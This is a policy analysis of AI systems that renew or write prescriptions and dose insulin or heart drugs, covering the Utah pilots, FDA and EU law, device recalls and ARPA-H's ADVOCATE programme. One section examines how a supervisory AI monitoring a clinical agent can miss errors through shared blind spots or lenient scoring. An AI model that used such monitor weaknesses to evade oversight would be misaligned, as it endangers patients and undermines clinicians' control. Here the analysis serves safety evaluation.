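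Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, examined the contract in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says courts have not settled the question, mostly because few such claims have reached them. She considers most of the drugs low risk.

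Her larger concern is scope creep, in which a vendor wins approval for a modest system and then extends it with much less scrutiny. Utah has already let a second company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric drugs, and by October four companies had pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Pavelle hopes to add more diabetes drugs and GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic once Doctronic has shown that the system is safe.

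Adding drugs could be reasonable if each new one went through its own period of review, but the agreement does not require that. The parties can change its terms in writing without consulting the medical board. If advance review by doctors ends one drug class at a time, an injectable diabetes drug could join the metabolic class after doctors had finished their 250 reviews there, perhaps mostly of renewals for metformin and levothyroxine. The AI could then renew the new drug without a doctor having checked any of its decisions about that drug in advance.

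## First prescriptions by AI, and who may authorise them

Doctronic's system renews treatment that a doctor has already chosen. On 5 October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system chooses the treatment itself for adults with mild or moderate acne. Choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one, and Utah's permission does not settle whether federal law allows an AI system to make that choice.

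### What a first prescription adds to a renewal

Whoever writes a first prescription has to identify the condition, choose among the drugs that treat it and set a starting dose. A patient who asks for a renewal has usually taken the drug for months without serious trouble, which is useful evidence that it suits her, but a new patient has no such record.

Isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne, shows how much can depend on these steps. It causes serious birth defects, so American prescribers, pharmacies and patients must all enrol in a safety programme, and patients who could become pregnant need pregnancy tests before and during treatment. The usual dose is 0.5 to 1 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, or 30 to 60 mg for someone who weighs 60 kg. The prescriber also has to know what else the patient takes, because tetracycline antibiotics, another common acne treatment, can raise the pressure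 around the brain when combined with isotretinoin. On the first day the doctor has only the patient's medical history and a few tests, but by the second month the doctor can also see how she has responded to her dose.

Nolla's system is not allowed to prescribe isotretinoin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the ban covers all oral acne drugs, including hormonal ones. The system can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Little of a topical drug reaches the bloodstream, so the most likely serious mistake is probably a wrong diagnosis. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne, and tretinoin can irritate it.

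### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla's patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system maps the skin and recommends a treatment, but the company allows it to choose only from approved treatment plans. Patients then check in every week, and those who are not improving go to a clinician. Doctronic's agreement does not require such follow-up for every patient, so Nolla has a much better chance of finding out when a prescription was wrong.

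The system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs. The pregnancy rule relies on the patient's answer, so it will miss a woman who does not yet know she is pregnant.

Accounts of the doctors' role differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no exclusions "across hundreds of cases". Doctors then review its decisions weekly after prescribing, and eventually audit at least 10% of them each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients with one doctor checking each prescription, a second stage of 500 patients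 with daily reviews after prescribing, and then weekly reviews of a sample. A hundred patients could supply hundreds of cases only if doctors reviewed several prescriptions per patient.

If the rule in force requires two doctors, it is worth keeping, because either doctor can stop a prescription by questioning it.

Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the company, and an agreement rate does not measure how serious the disagreements were. No results from the pilot itself appear to be public yet.

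Some of Nolla's terms are stricter than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and requires it to submit those terms to the state before launch. Nolla must report any severe injury or critical system failure to regulators within 24 hours. Such an event also suspends autonomous prescribing until further notice, and doctors go back to checking everything. This suspension is the closest equivalent in the Utah pilots to a trading firm's kill switch.

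The agreement also partly addresses the problem that Practice Fusion's opioid alert exposed. Nolla may not sell patients' data, and it must label any advertisement and disclose who paid for it. But it may still show advertisements, so a patient could see one for a sponsor's acne cream during a consultation.

### Psychiatric renewals, and a fourth company

The pilot agreement that Legion Health signed in mid-March 2026 covers only renewals. The company's chatbot cannot diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. It can renew long-term psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common group of antidepressants, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

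To qualify for refills through Legion Health's AI, a patient must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy is referred to a human clinician at once. These are the right warning signs, but they may be hard for a chatbot to detect. People often hide suicidal thoughts, and someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever. Refusing a renewal is also risky, because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

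The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies the pilot by pointing out that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate mental health care. The service requires a psychiatrist's treatment plan, so it cannot directly help residents who have no psychiatrist. It could help them indirectly if psychiatrists use the time saved on renewals to take on more patients.

Legion has the clearest targets. A doctor checks the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the required agreement rate is above 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors check the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, and the required rate rises to above 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, random samples are checked monthly.

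Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's. The rate rises to 97% if approval by either of two doctors counts as agreement, which would pass Nolla's test but still fail Legion's. Whether a system advances can therefore depend on how the state counts disagreements. Oddly, Nolla has the lowest target although its system has the hardest task, but the safety of acne creams may justify this.

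The third renewal company, August AI, has an app that will authorise routine refills, but its pilot had not begun by 8 October. The pilot falls under the state's general rules for refill pilots, which require a doctor to review each renewal at first, allow the company to advance only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement, and exclude controlled substances.

In its answers, the state also clarified that an amendment required 250 reviewed prescriptions for each of Doctronic's drug groups separately, and that flecainide and butalbital are no longer on the list.

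### Who checks the companies

Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots in October. For Nolla and similar pilots, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and stress-test the safety rules. Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two large hospital systems, have joined the state's programme, according to Bruce.

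Practising clinicians and a working group from the state medical board also review proposals before approval. This is an improvement on Doctronic's launch, which the board learned about afterwards.

An auditor can use decision logs to check that the system followed its rules, but not to check whether a rash it treated as acne was something else. For that, the auditor would need a dermatologist to examine some of the patients, or at least their photographs.

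The state also says it writes agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to believe of a business that charges $4.99 and must offer free consultations with a doctor at any hour, because every case the AI handles alone saves a doctor's time.

### How well language models choose treatments

Most published evidence on how language models prescribe comes from written cases or old medical records. Three studies from 2025 tested different parts of prescribing.

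In *First, Do NOHARM*, David Wu, Fateme Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 31 models 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists had judged the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. About 77% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. The best models still scored about ten percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors.

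This is encouraging about the best models, but it raises a concern about how Utah limits them. A short list of permitted drugs prevents many harmful prescriptions, but it can't make a system order a necessary test or ask a necessary question. A reviewer can easily miss these omissions too. For example, an AI might recommend a common contraceptive pill containing oestrogen without asking about migraines. The prescription would look ordinary, but the pill raises the risk of a stroke in women whose migraines begin with flashing lights.

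Jasmine Ong and colleagues, writing in *Cell Reports Medicine*, tested whether a language model could catch other people's prescribing errors. They put 91 errors into 40 written cases from 16 medical specialties and compared pharmacists, the model, and pharmacists using the model. Pharmacists using the model did best, and on errors that could cause serious harm they were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. But their overall accuracy was only 61%, so a second check by a person and a machine together still isn't a dependable safeguard for hard cases.

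*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, by Oliver Normand and colleagues, tested a system on the real records of 277 National Health Service patients in north-west England. The system flagged every patient who had a problem with their medicines and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who did not. But it identified all the problems and the right remedies for only 47% of patients. It usually had the relevant facts about the drugs, and its most common failure was misjudging the patient's circumstances, for example by applying a standard guideline to someone it did not suit. One clinician decided the right answers, and no other doctors attempted the same reviews, so the study can't show whether the system did better or worse than they would have.

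The gap between those two results matters for prescribing because recognising that something is wrong is enough to escalate a renewal, but a first prescription requires choosing the right remedy. Current models are much stronger than the models in all three studies and would probably score better.

Acne is also far easier than most of the cases in these tests, and Nolla's system has only a few creams to choose from. The results are more relevant to the company's plans. Fadul told KSL that Nolla is exploring birth control, hopes to treat patients from age 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza.

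### When prescribing software is a medical device

American law defines a medical device by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises clinicians, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from instruments and laboratory tests.
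2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it offered a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. The exemption still does not cover software that advises patients directly or acts without a professional.

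Nolla's system appears to fail the first condition because it analyses photographs of skin, which the FDA counts as medical images when software uses them for a medical purpose. Once doctors review its prescriptions only after they are issued, it also fails the third and fourth. Legion's and Doctronic's systems, which work mainly from text, might qualify while a doctor checks each renewal, but qualifying would be much harder once that check ends. Removing the doctor can therefore change the software's legal status even if its code stays the same.

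A new type of device with low or moderate risk usually reaches the American market through the FDA's De Novo process. The company submits evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA sets conditions for similar products. The FDA has already set such conditions for software that adjusts insulin doses.

A product sold to thousands of patients can still be a medical device, subject to FDA regulation, even if it does a job that doctors used to do. A company could object that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate and the FDA does not. This objection has some force because Congress has long left doctors' decisions to the states, but accepting it would also make insulin-dosing software hard to regulate.

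### What Utah cannot waive

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, the Associated Press reported. That position does not change the law, and a later head of the agency could reverse the position. It also means that no federal reviewer has had to examine the evidence for these systems. Only the government can enforce the federal device law, so patients cannot sue under it, although they can still sue for injuries under state law.

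Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can suspend state requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a device and, if so, whether it needed and received the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

Utah's own documents support her view of the limits of a waiver. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs and producing them if the state asks. The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement or approval of the technology, so the "regulatory approval" in news reports is only a promise by the state to suspend some of its rules.

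Federal law also restricts who can prescribe. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and states decide who gets a licence. In Utah's pilots, every prescription therefore goes out under the name and licence of a supervising doctor. That name accurately identifies the prescriber as long as a doctor checks each case.

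In later stages, the doctor may have approved only the rules the AI follows. Doctors already do something similar with standing orders, which let nurses or pharmacists give a vaccine to anyone who meets set criteria. But under a standing order, a licensed person still meets the patient and decides whether the criteria apply. No court appears to have ruled on whether a doctor's name is enough to authorise a prescription when software makes that decision.

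### The Healthy Technology Act

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) in Congress. The bill would count an AI system as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state has authorised the system under state statute to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it as a device.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

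H.R. 238 would require more than Utah does now, though many people would see it as a radical step. Its second condition would require federal reviewers to make a decision that the FDA has so far chosen not to make. Nolla's system would not qualify without the agency's authorisation, and lawyers could argue over whether a temporary agreement with a state office meets the first condition. The bill does not specify how much evidence the FDA should require, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to authorise an autonomous prescriber.

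### Other states

Arizona and Texas have also created AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January, according to Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*. Creating a sandbox does not by itself permit AI to prescribe.

Two model bills would go further by creating permanent rules. One is the *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. It provides for an advisory board on autonomous clinical practice. It does not cover software that only advises a clinician who keeps the authority to decide, a distinction similar to the one in federal device law.

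The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. The institute, a think tank, wants to stop doctors from blocking competitors to protect their own work, as professions sometimes do. But in Utah, criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards led the state to reconsider flecainide. A supermajority rule could let a minority of a board delay a restriction after evidence of harm had appeared.

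Some officials are taking a stricter approach. Mississippi's *House Bill 1717*, as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to review and approve any AI output used in a diagnosis, treatment plan or order, and would require secure records of who did so. Rohit Chopra, the California official responsible for business licensing, said in November that licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*. A company with permission in Utah could therefore need a doctor's approval for every prescription elsewhere.

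### Medical device law and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union treats even advisory prescribing software as a medical device. In 2017 its highest court considered a program that checked the drugs a doctor wanted to prescribe against the patient's data and warned the doctor of interactions and excessive doses. The court held that the program was a device because its maker intended it for a medical purpose, even though it did not act directly on the patient's body. Much software of this kind would be exempt from device regulation in the United States.

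Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the risk class of software depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that chose Nolla's creams would probably be in class IIa, while software that chose isotretinoin could well be in class III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the company can sell it.

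The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, good training data, automatic logs and human oversight for AI in devices that need this outside assessment. A person must be able to understand the system's limits and intervene or stop it, but need not approve each decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay them until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through device law. The device rules already apply.

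Neither law lets software issue a prescription. EU rules on cross-border health care define a prescription as issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to do so, and each country decides which professions qualify. A European version of Nolla's pilot would therefore need a notified body's certificate before its first patient. Unless the country changed its law, a doctor or another authorised professional would also have to issue each prescription.

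## Insulin pumps that set their own dose, and a plan for heart drugs

Utah's prescribing pilots are new and small, but for about a decade the FDA has allowed machines to set insulin doses without anyone approving each one. Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it and have to take it for life. A few hours with too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood turns acidic. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and death, sometimes while the patient is asleep.

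### From sensor to dose and back

A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to a controller, a program that usually runs on the insulin pump itself. Control-IQ, a widely used controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead. The controller raises the slow background flow of insulin if the predicted level is high, and reduces or stops it if the level is low. The cycle repeats with each new reading, up to 288 times a day. The program follows fixed mathematical rules and contains no language model. Users still enter their meals and confirm the doses for them, because insulin acts too slowly for the controller to handle a large meal by itself.

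Control-IQ can also give an extra dose, called a correction. Dexcom, which makes a compatible sensor, explains that this happens when the predicted level is above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The program calculates the dose that would bring the level down to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Suppose the prediction is 230, one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40, and no earlier insulin is still working. The correction is:

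(230 − 110) ÷ 40 × 60% = 1.8 units

That should lower her glucose by 72, to 158. If a unit actually lowers it by 50, her glucose falls to 140, which is still healthy, and later readings show the faster fall in time for the program to cut the background flow. A patient's settings can therefore be somewhat wrong without causing harm. But the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for several hours, so the program starts with only part of the full correction.

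### When the sensor is wrong

Now suppose a faulty sensor leads to the same prediction of 230 when her glucose is actually steady at 120. The pump gives the same 1.8 units, and her glucose falls toward 48, low enough to impair her thinking.

Control-IQ limits each automatic correction to 6 units and allows at most one an hour. The 6-unit cap doesn't prevent the 1.8-unit dose, which is an ordinary size. If the sensor is still wrong an hour later, the program subtracts the insulin still at work, perhaps 1.4 units, from the 3 units it calculates she needs, and delivers 60% of the remainder, or 0.96 units. Subtracting the active insulin keeps the corrections from adding up without limit, but the two doses together could still lower her glucose by 110. The automatic stop for low glucose would not come on, because it relies on the same faulty sensor.

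Only a separate source of information can reliably catch this error. She might feel shaky and check her blood with a fingerstick, or the sensor might detect its own fault and stop sending readings. Missing readings are much easier to handle than false ones. According to an FDA file republished by the consultancy Innolitics, a rival system called Omnipod 5 switches to a restricted mode after 20 minutes without readings and gives no more than its preprogrammed background flow.

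Glucose sensors can read too high or too low. In 2024 Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because a small number could read too high, according to the FDA. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* reported two injuries and no deaths. A later fault made sensors read too low, and by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with it, according to the FDA. NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* says the company traced the problem to one production line. The FDA warned that people might skip insulin or eat too much because of a false reading, so a faulty sensor can cause harm even without automated dosing.

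### The evidence the FDA requires

Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ in July 2019, and the agency agreed that December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out "special controls", conditions that every product of this type must meet. They match each known risk with evidence:

| Risk | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Wrong doses | Clinical data covering the intended patients and realistic situations, for each type of insulin unless the maker can justify leaving one out |
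| Different results in children | Data from children, or a label that warns against using the device for them |
| Lost connections | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after an interruption |
| A poor sensor or pump | Performance standards for connected devices, and normally a link only to sensors and pumps the FDA has cleared for this use |
| Mistakes by users | A study in which typical users operate the device safely, and a training plan |
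| Malfunctions that nobody can explain | A stored record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections |

The maker must also trace every hazard to a control and show that the control works in the finished design. It must agree with the sensor and pump makers on who will investigate complaints and report injuries. If the FDA considers it necessary, the maker must keep collecting data after launch to look for rare harms.

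The rule sets no threshold for accuracy or safety. It repeatedly requires whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which gives reviewers discretion over new designs but makes the standard hard for outsiders to predict. Later products can take a shorter route by showing substantial equivalence to one already on the market. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026) records that the FDA cleared a version of Tandem's newer controller this way in April.

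When the FDA authorised the original version of the software in 2019, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed doses could still occur, according to MobiHealthNews.

### What the trials found

The main trial of Control-IQ, which Sue Brown and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to use either Control-IQ (112 people) or a sensor and a pump that did not adjust itself in this way (56 people) for six months. Time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. People using Control-IQ also spent slightly less time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL).

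Newer evidence comes from people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* describes a 13-week trial in which 319 of them used either the controller or daily injections, and both groups wore glucose sensors. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the controller and from 51% to 52% with injections.

Results outside trials look similar. In 2021, Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev reported that typical time in range rose from 64% to 74% among 9,451 people who had used Control-IQ for a year. The study had no comparison group and left out people who stopped using the system within the year, but it makes it unlikely that the benefit depended on the close attention patients get in a trial.

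These are large benefits for a system that acts alone most of the day. But none of the trials was big enough to reveal rare software faults, and several appeared after the products went on sale.

### A phone app that drained the pump

On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app displays the pump's data and can instruct it to deliver a meal dose, but it does not run Control-IQ. A fault made the app crash repeatedly, and the phone restarted it each time. The extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery, and insulin delivery stopped when the pump shut down.

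The fault emerged after the release, when users reported pumps shutting down unexpectedly. Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries* says the pump gave low-battery warnings, but these did not prevent every injury. Tandem sent customers a warning on 27 March and offered a corrected version. By 15 April, the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries among 85,863 devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. That is about one injury for every 380 devices in two months. No deaths were reported.

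The first repair did not fully work. According to the FDA, Tandem told customers on 9 August that batteries might still run down after the update, and it released another version on 20 August, six months after the faulty one. Testing only the dosing program would not have found this problem, because the program's calculations were correct.

Other faults did affect the dose. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software defect that made Control-IQ+ misjudge a patient's glucose trend after a gap in sensor data, if the level before or after the gap was above 255. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The special controls require makers to test for safe treatment after a lost connection, so the regulator had foreseen this hazard. A separate defect could trigger an unexpected correction in pumps paired with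 Dexcom's G7 sensor, and RegDataLab (2025) lists 122,958 pumps in that recall.

The newest of these recalls, announced in November 2026, has the most reported injuries. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps can wrongly detect a blocked tube and stop delivering insulin until the user responds to the alarm, according to Newsroom America (2026). By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Stopping is the right response to a real blockage, but a patient whose pump stops is in danger within hours. A trading firm, by contrast, is usually safer after a kill switch stops a runaway program.

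### ADVOCATE: an AI agent for heart patients

The American government wants to extend autonomous dosing from insulin to heart drugs. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, published *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), inviting teams to build an AI agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. A doctor would "prescribe" the agent, which would talk to the patient between visits, read her health record and data from her wearable devices, and adjust her prescriptions within limits set by the hospital. The document also allows for new prescriptions. A second AI system, the supervisory agent, would monitor the first and decide which of its actions a clinician should see.

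There is a strong case for trying AI agents in heart failure care. Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that about 7.7 million Americans have heart failure. Doctors treat it with four classes of drug and raise the doses in steps over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood tests. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were taking the target doses of at least three of the four classes. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist.

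ARPA-H announced the winning teams on 9 September, about three months later than it first planned. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build a heart agent, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group, will test the systems in their clinics. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the systems. The programme has a budget of $62.7 million.

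Counting from September 2026, its 39-month timetable runs as follows:

| Due | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | First prototypes ready for limited testing with patients and clinicians |
| June 2027 | Independent tests on simulated patients begin, after which ARPA-H may drop some teams |
| June 2028 | Independent tests against cardiologists begin, with people using the agents |
| September 2028 | Applications to the FDA, and a second round of cuts |
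| December 2029 | End of randomised studies comparing the agents with usual care |

The project is therefore still at the design stage in late 2026. The heart agent needs authorisation as a medical device. Atman plans to ask the FDA after a year for permission to run a clinical trial, and to apply for authorisation within two years through De Novo, the route that Control-IQ took. The supervisor would instead be submitted to the FDA for acceptance as a tool for evaluating other devices.

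On this schedule, the applications are submitted before the large randomised studies start. The FDA could still require trial results before authorisation, and it had results from a six-month randomised trial when it authorised Control-IQ. Requiring them here would be wise, because tests on simulated patients can't show whether real patients take their tablets or mention feeling faint.

ARPA-H's targets also leave a lot of room for harm. The rate of serious errors must be below 5% in the first round of tests and below 3% in the second. If that applies to each change of dose, and a patient needs 12 changes to reach the full dose of all four drugs, the chance of at least one serious error at a rate of 3% is:

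1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 31%

These are research targets, not a standard for general use, and the supervisor is meant to catch many of the errors.

### Why heart drugs are harder than insulin

An insulin controller gets 288 readings a day, or about 26,000 over three months. After a doctor raises the dose of a heart-failure drug that affects the kidneys, the next blood test usually comes one or two weeks later, so the heart agent gets perhaps a dozen potassium results in the same three months. The controller can start with a rough estimate and correct it within the hour, but the heart agent has to be nearly right each time, because potassium can reach a dangerous level before the next test and the patient may not feel it.

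Insulin dosing also has an unusually clear aim. A glucose reading of 230 mg/dL is too high and 48 is too low, and doctors agree on the target range for most patients. In heart failure, the agent has to balance a lower risk of death against falling blood pressure and worsening kidney function. No measurement shows whether a higher dose has saved a particular patient's life. If a patient feels dizzy on a dose that trials support, a cardiologist might reduce the dose or ask her to put up with the dizziness for two weeks, depending on what matters to her.

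The drug in the pump never changes either. As with a renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The pump sets only the dose and its timing, a much narrower job than the heart agent's.

Blood pressure tablets may be the drugs most like insulin, since patients can measure their blood pressure at home every day, although doctors disagree about how low it should go. Antidepressants take weeks to work, and the evidence of success is mostly what the patient reports. Statins lower cholesterol, and a blood test shows this within weeks, but no patient's record can show a heart attack that the drug prevented. The success of insulin pumps is good evidence for automating blood pressure treatment, but weak evidence for automating treatment with antidepressants or statins.

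### Can one AI supervise another?

ARPA-H wants the supervisor to let the agent act without clinicians approving its decisions in advance. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, considers the supervisor harder to build than the agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Let e be the agent's rate of serious errors, s the share of those errors that the supervisor can't detect because it has the same blind spot, and m the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The rate of errors that reach patients is:

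e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Take an error rate of 3% and a supervisor that misses 5% of the errors it is able to detect:

| | Serious errors reaching patients, per 1,000 decisions | Chance of at least one in 12 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 30 | 31% |
| Supervisor with no shared blind spots | 1.5 | 2% |
| Supervisor that shares a third of them | 11 | 12% |

Even in the last case, the supervisor is worth having because it prevents almost two-thirds of the errors. But it misses about seven times as many errors as a calculation that ignores shared blind spots would predict, and making it better at catching errors outside those blind spots would hardly change the result.

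ARPA-H requires the two systems to be developed separately, partly so that the supervisor does not simply agree with the agent. However, it rules out building a new foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which such systems run. Both systems will therefore start from existing models, which tend to have been trained on much of the same text. Both will also train on records from the same hospitals. If those hospitals have habitually given older women doses that are too low, both systems could learn to treat the low dose as normal.

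The designs offer some protection. At Atman, a language model talks to the patient and reads her records, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions. UpDoc also checks each proposed action against rules written by clinicians. Stanford's supervisor will first look for unusual cases, then apply rules, and only then use an AI auditor that gives reasons for each judgement. Written rules and language models are likely to fail in different ways, so combining them is better than having two language models check each other. The combination helps little when both are missing the same data, such as the unseen test results that worry critics of Doctronic's pilot. A good supervisor could stop the process if there is no recent test, but that protects the patient only if the results on file are accurate and someone included the rule.

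ARPA-H's scoring could hide a supervisor's failure to catch errors. One target requires the supervisor to judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If the agent is right in 97% of cases, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97% and meet the target. The evaluators would learn much more by reporting separately how many of the agent's serious errors the supervisor caught and how many sound decisions it blocked. At the same accuracy, a supervisor that blocked 5% of sound decisions would send clinicians about 49 false alarms in every 1,000 decisions, compared with at most 30 alerts about real errors, enough to cause alert fatigue.

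A supervisor becomes more independent when it has evidence the agent lacks, just as a fingerstick provides a glucose reading that an insulin pump doesn't have. For heart drugs, this evidence could come from a new blood test that the supervisor orders or from a nurse's phone call to the patient.

It also needs a safe way to stop the agent. ARPA-H's plan calls for a "safe mode" when the agent's reasoning deteriorates, but doesn't specify what happens to the patient's doses then. Stopping some heart drugs suddenly is dangerous, while keeping the current dose is usually safe for a few days. But if a patient's potassium is already too high, keeping the current dose is dangerous, and a clinician has to change it the same day.

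## How much testing and human review would be enough

ARPA-H has published the rate of serious errors it will tolerate from its heart agents in testing. Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes no such rate, and neither do the American rules for trading agents. Without a tolerated error rate, nobody can say whether a given amount of testing or review is enough, but simple calculations show how much harm could go undetected with each amount.

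### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system has handled n independent cases and none caused harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3%.

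Here is the same rule applied to prescription renewals:

| Cases without harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful renewals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first two rows match Utah's original plan, in which doctors check 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce says Doctronic must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second begins, but 250 renewals without harm cannot rule out a rate of one harmful renewal in 83.

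Testing 250 cases across 192 drugs averages 1.3 cases per drug. Utah's later requirement of 250 cases in each drug group is much better, but it still provides only about six for each of the 42 heart and circulation drugs. With six cases and no errors, the full formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. That is too pessimistic for a drug that closely resembles others on the list, since evidence about one statin partly applies to another, though much less to a diuretic.

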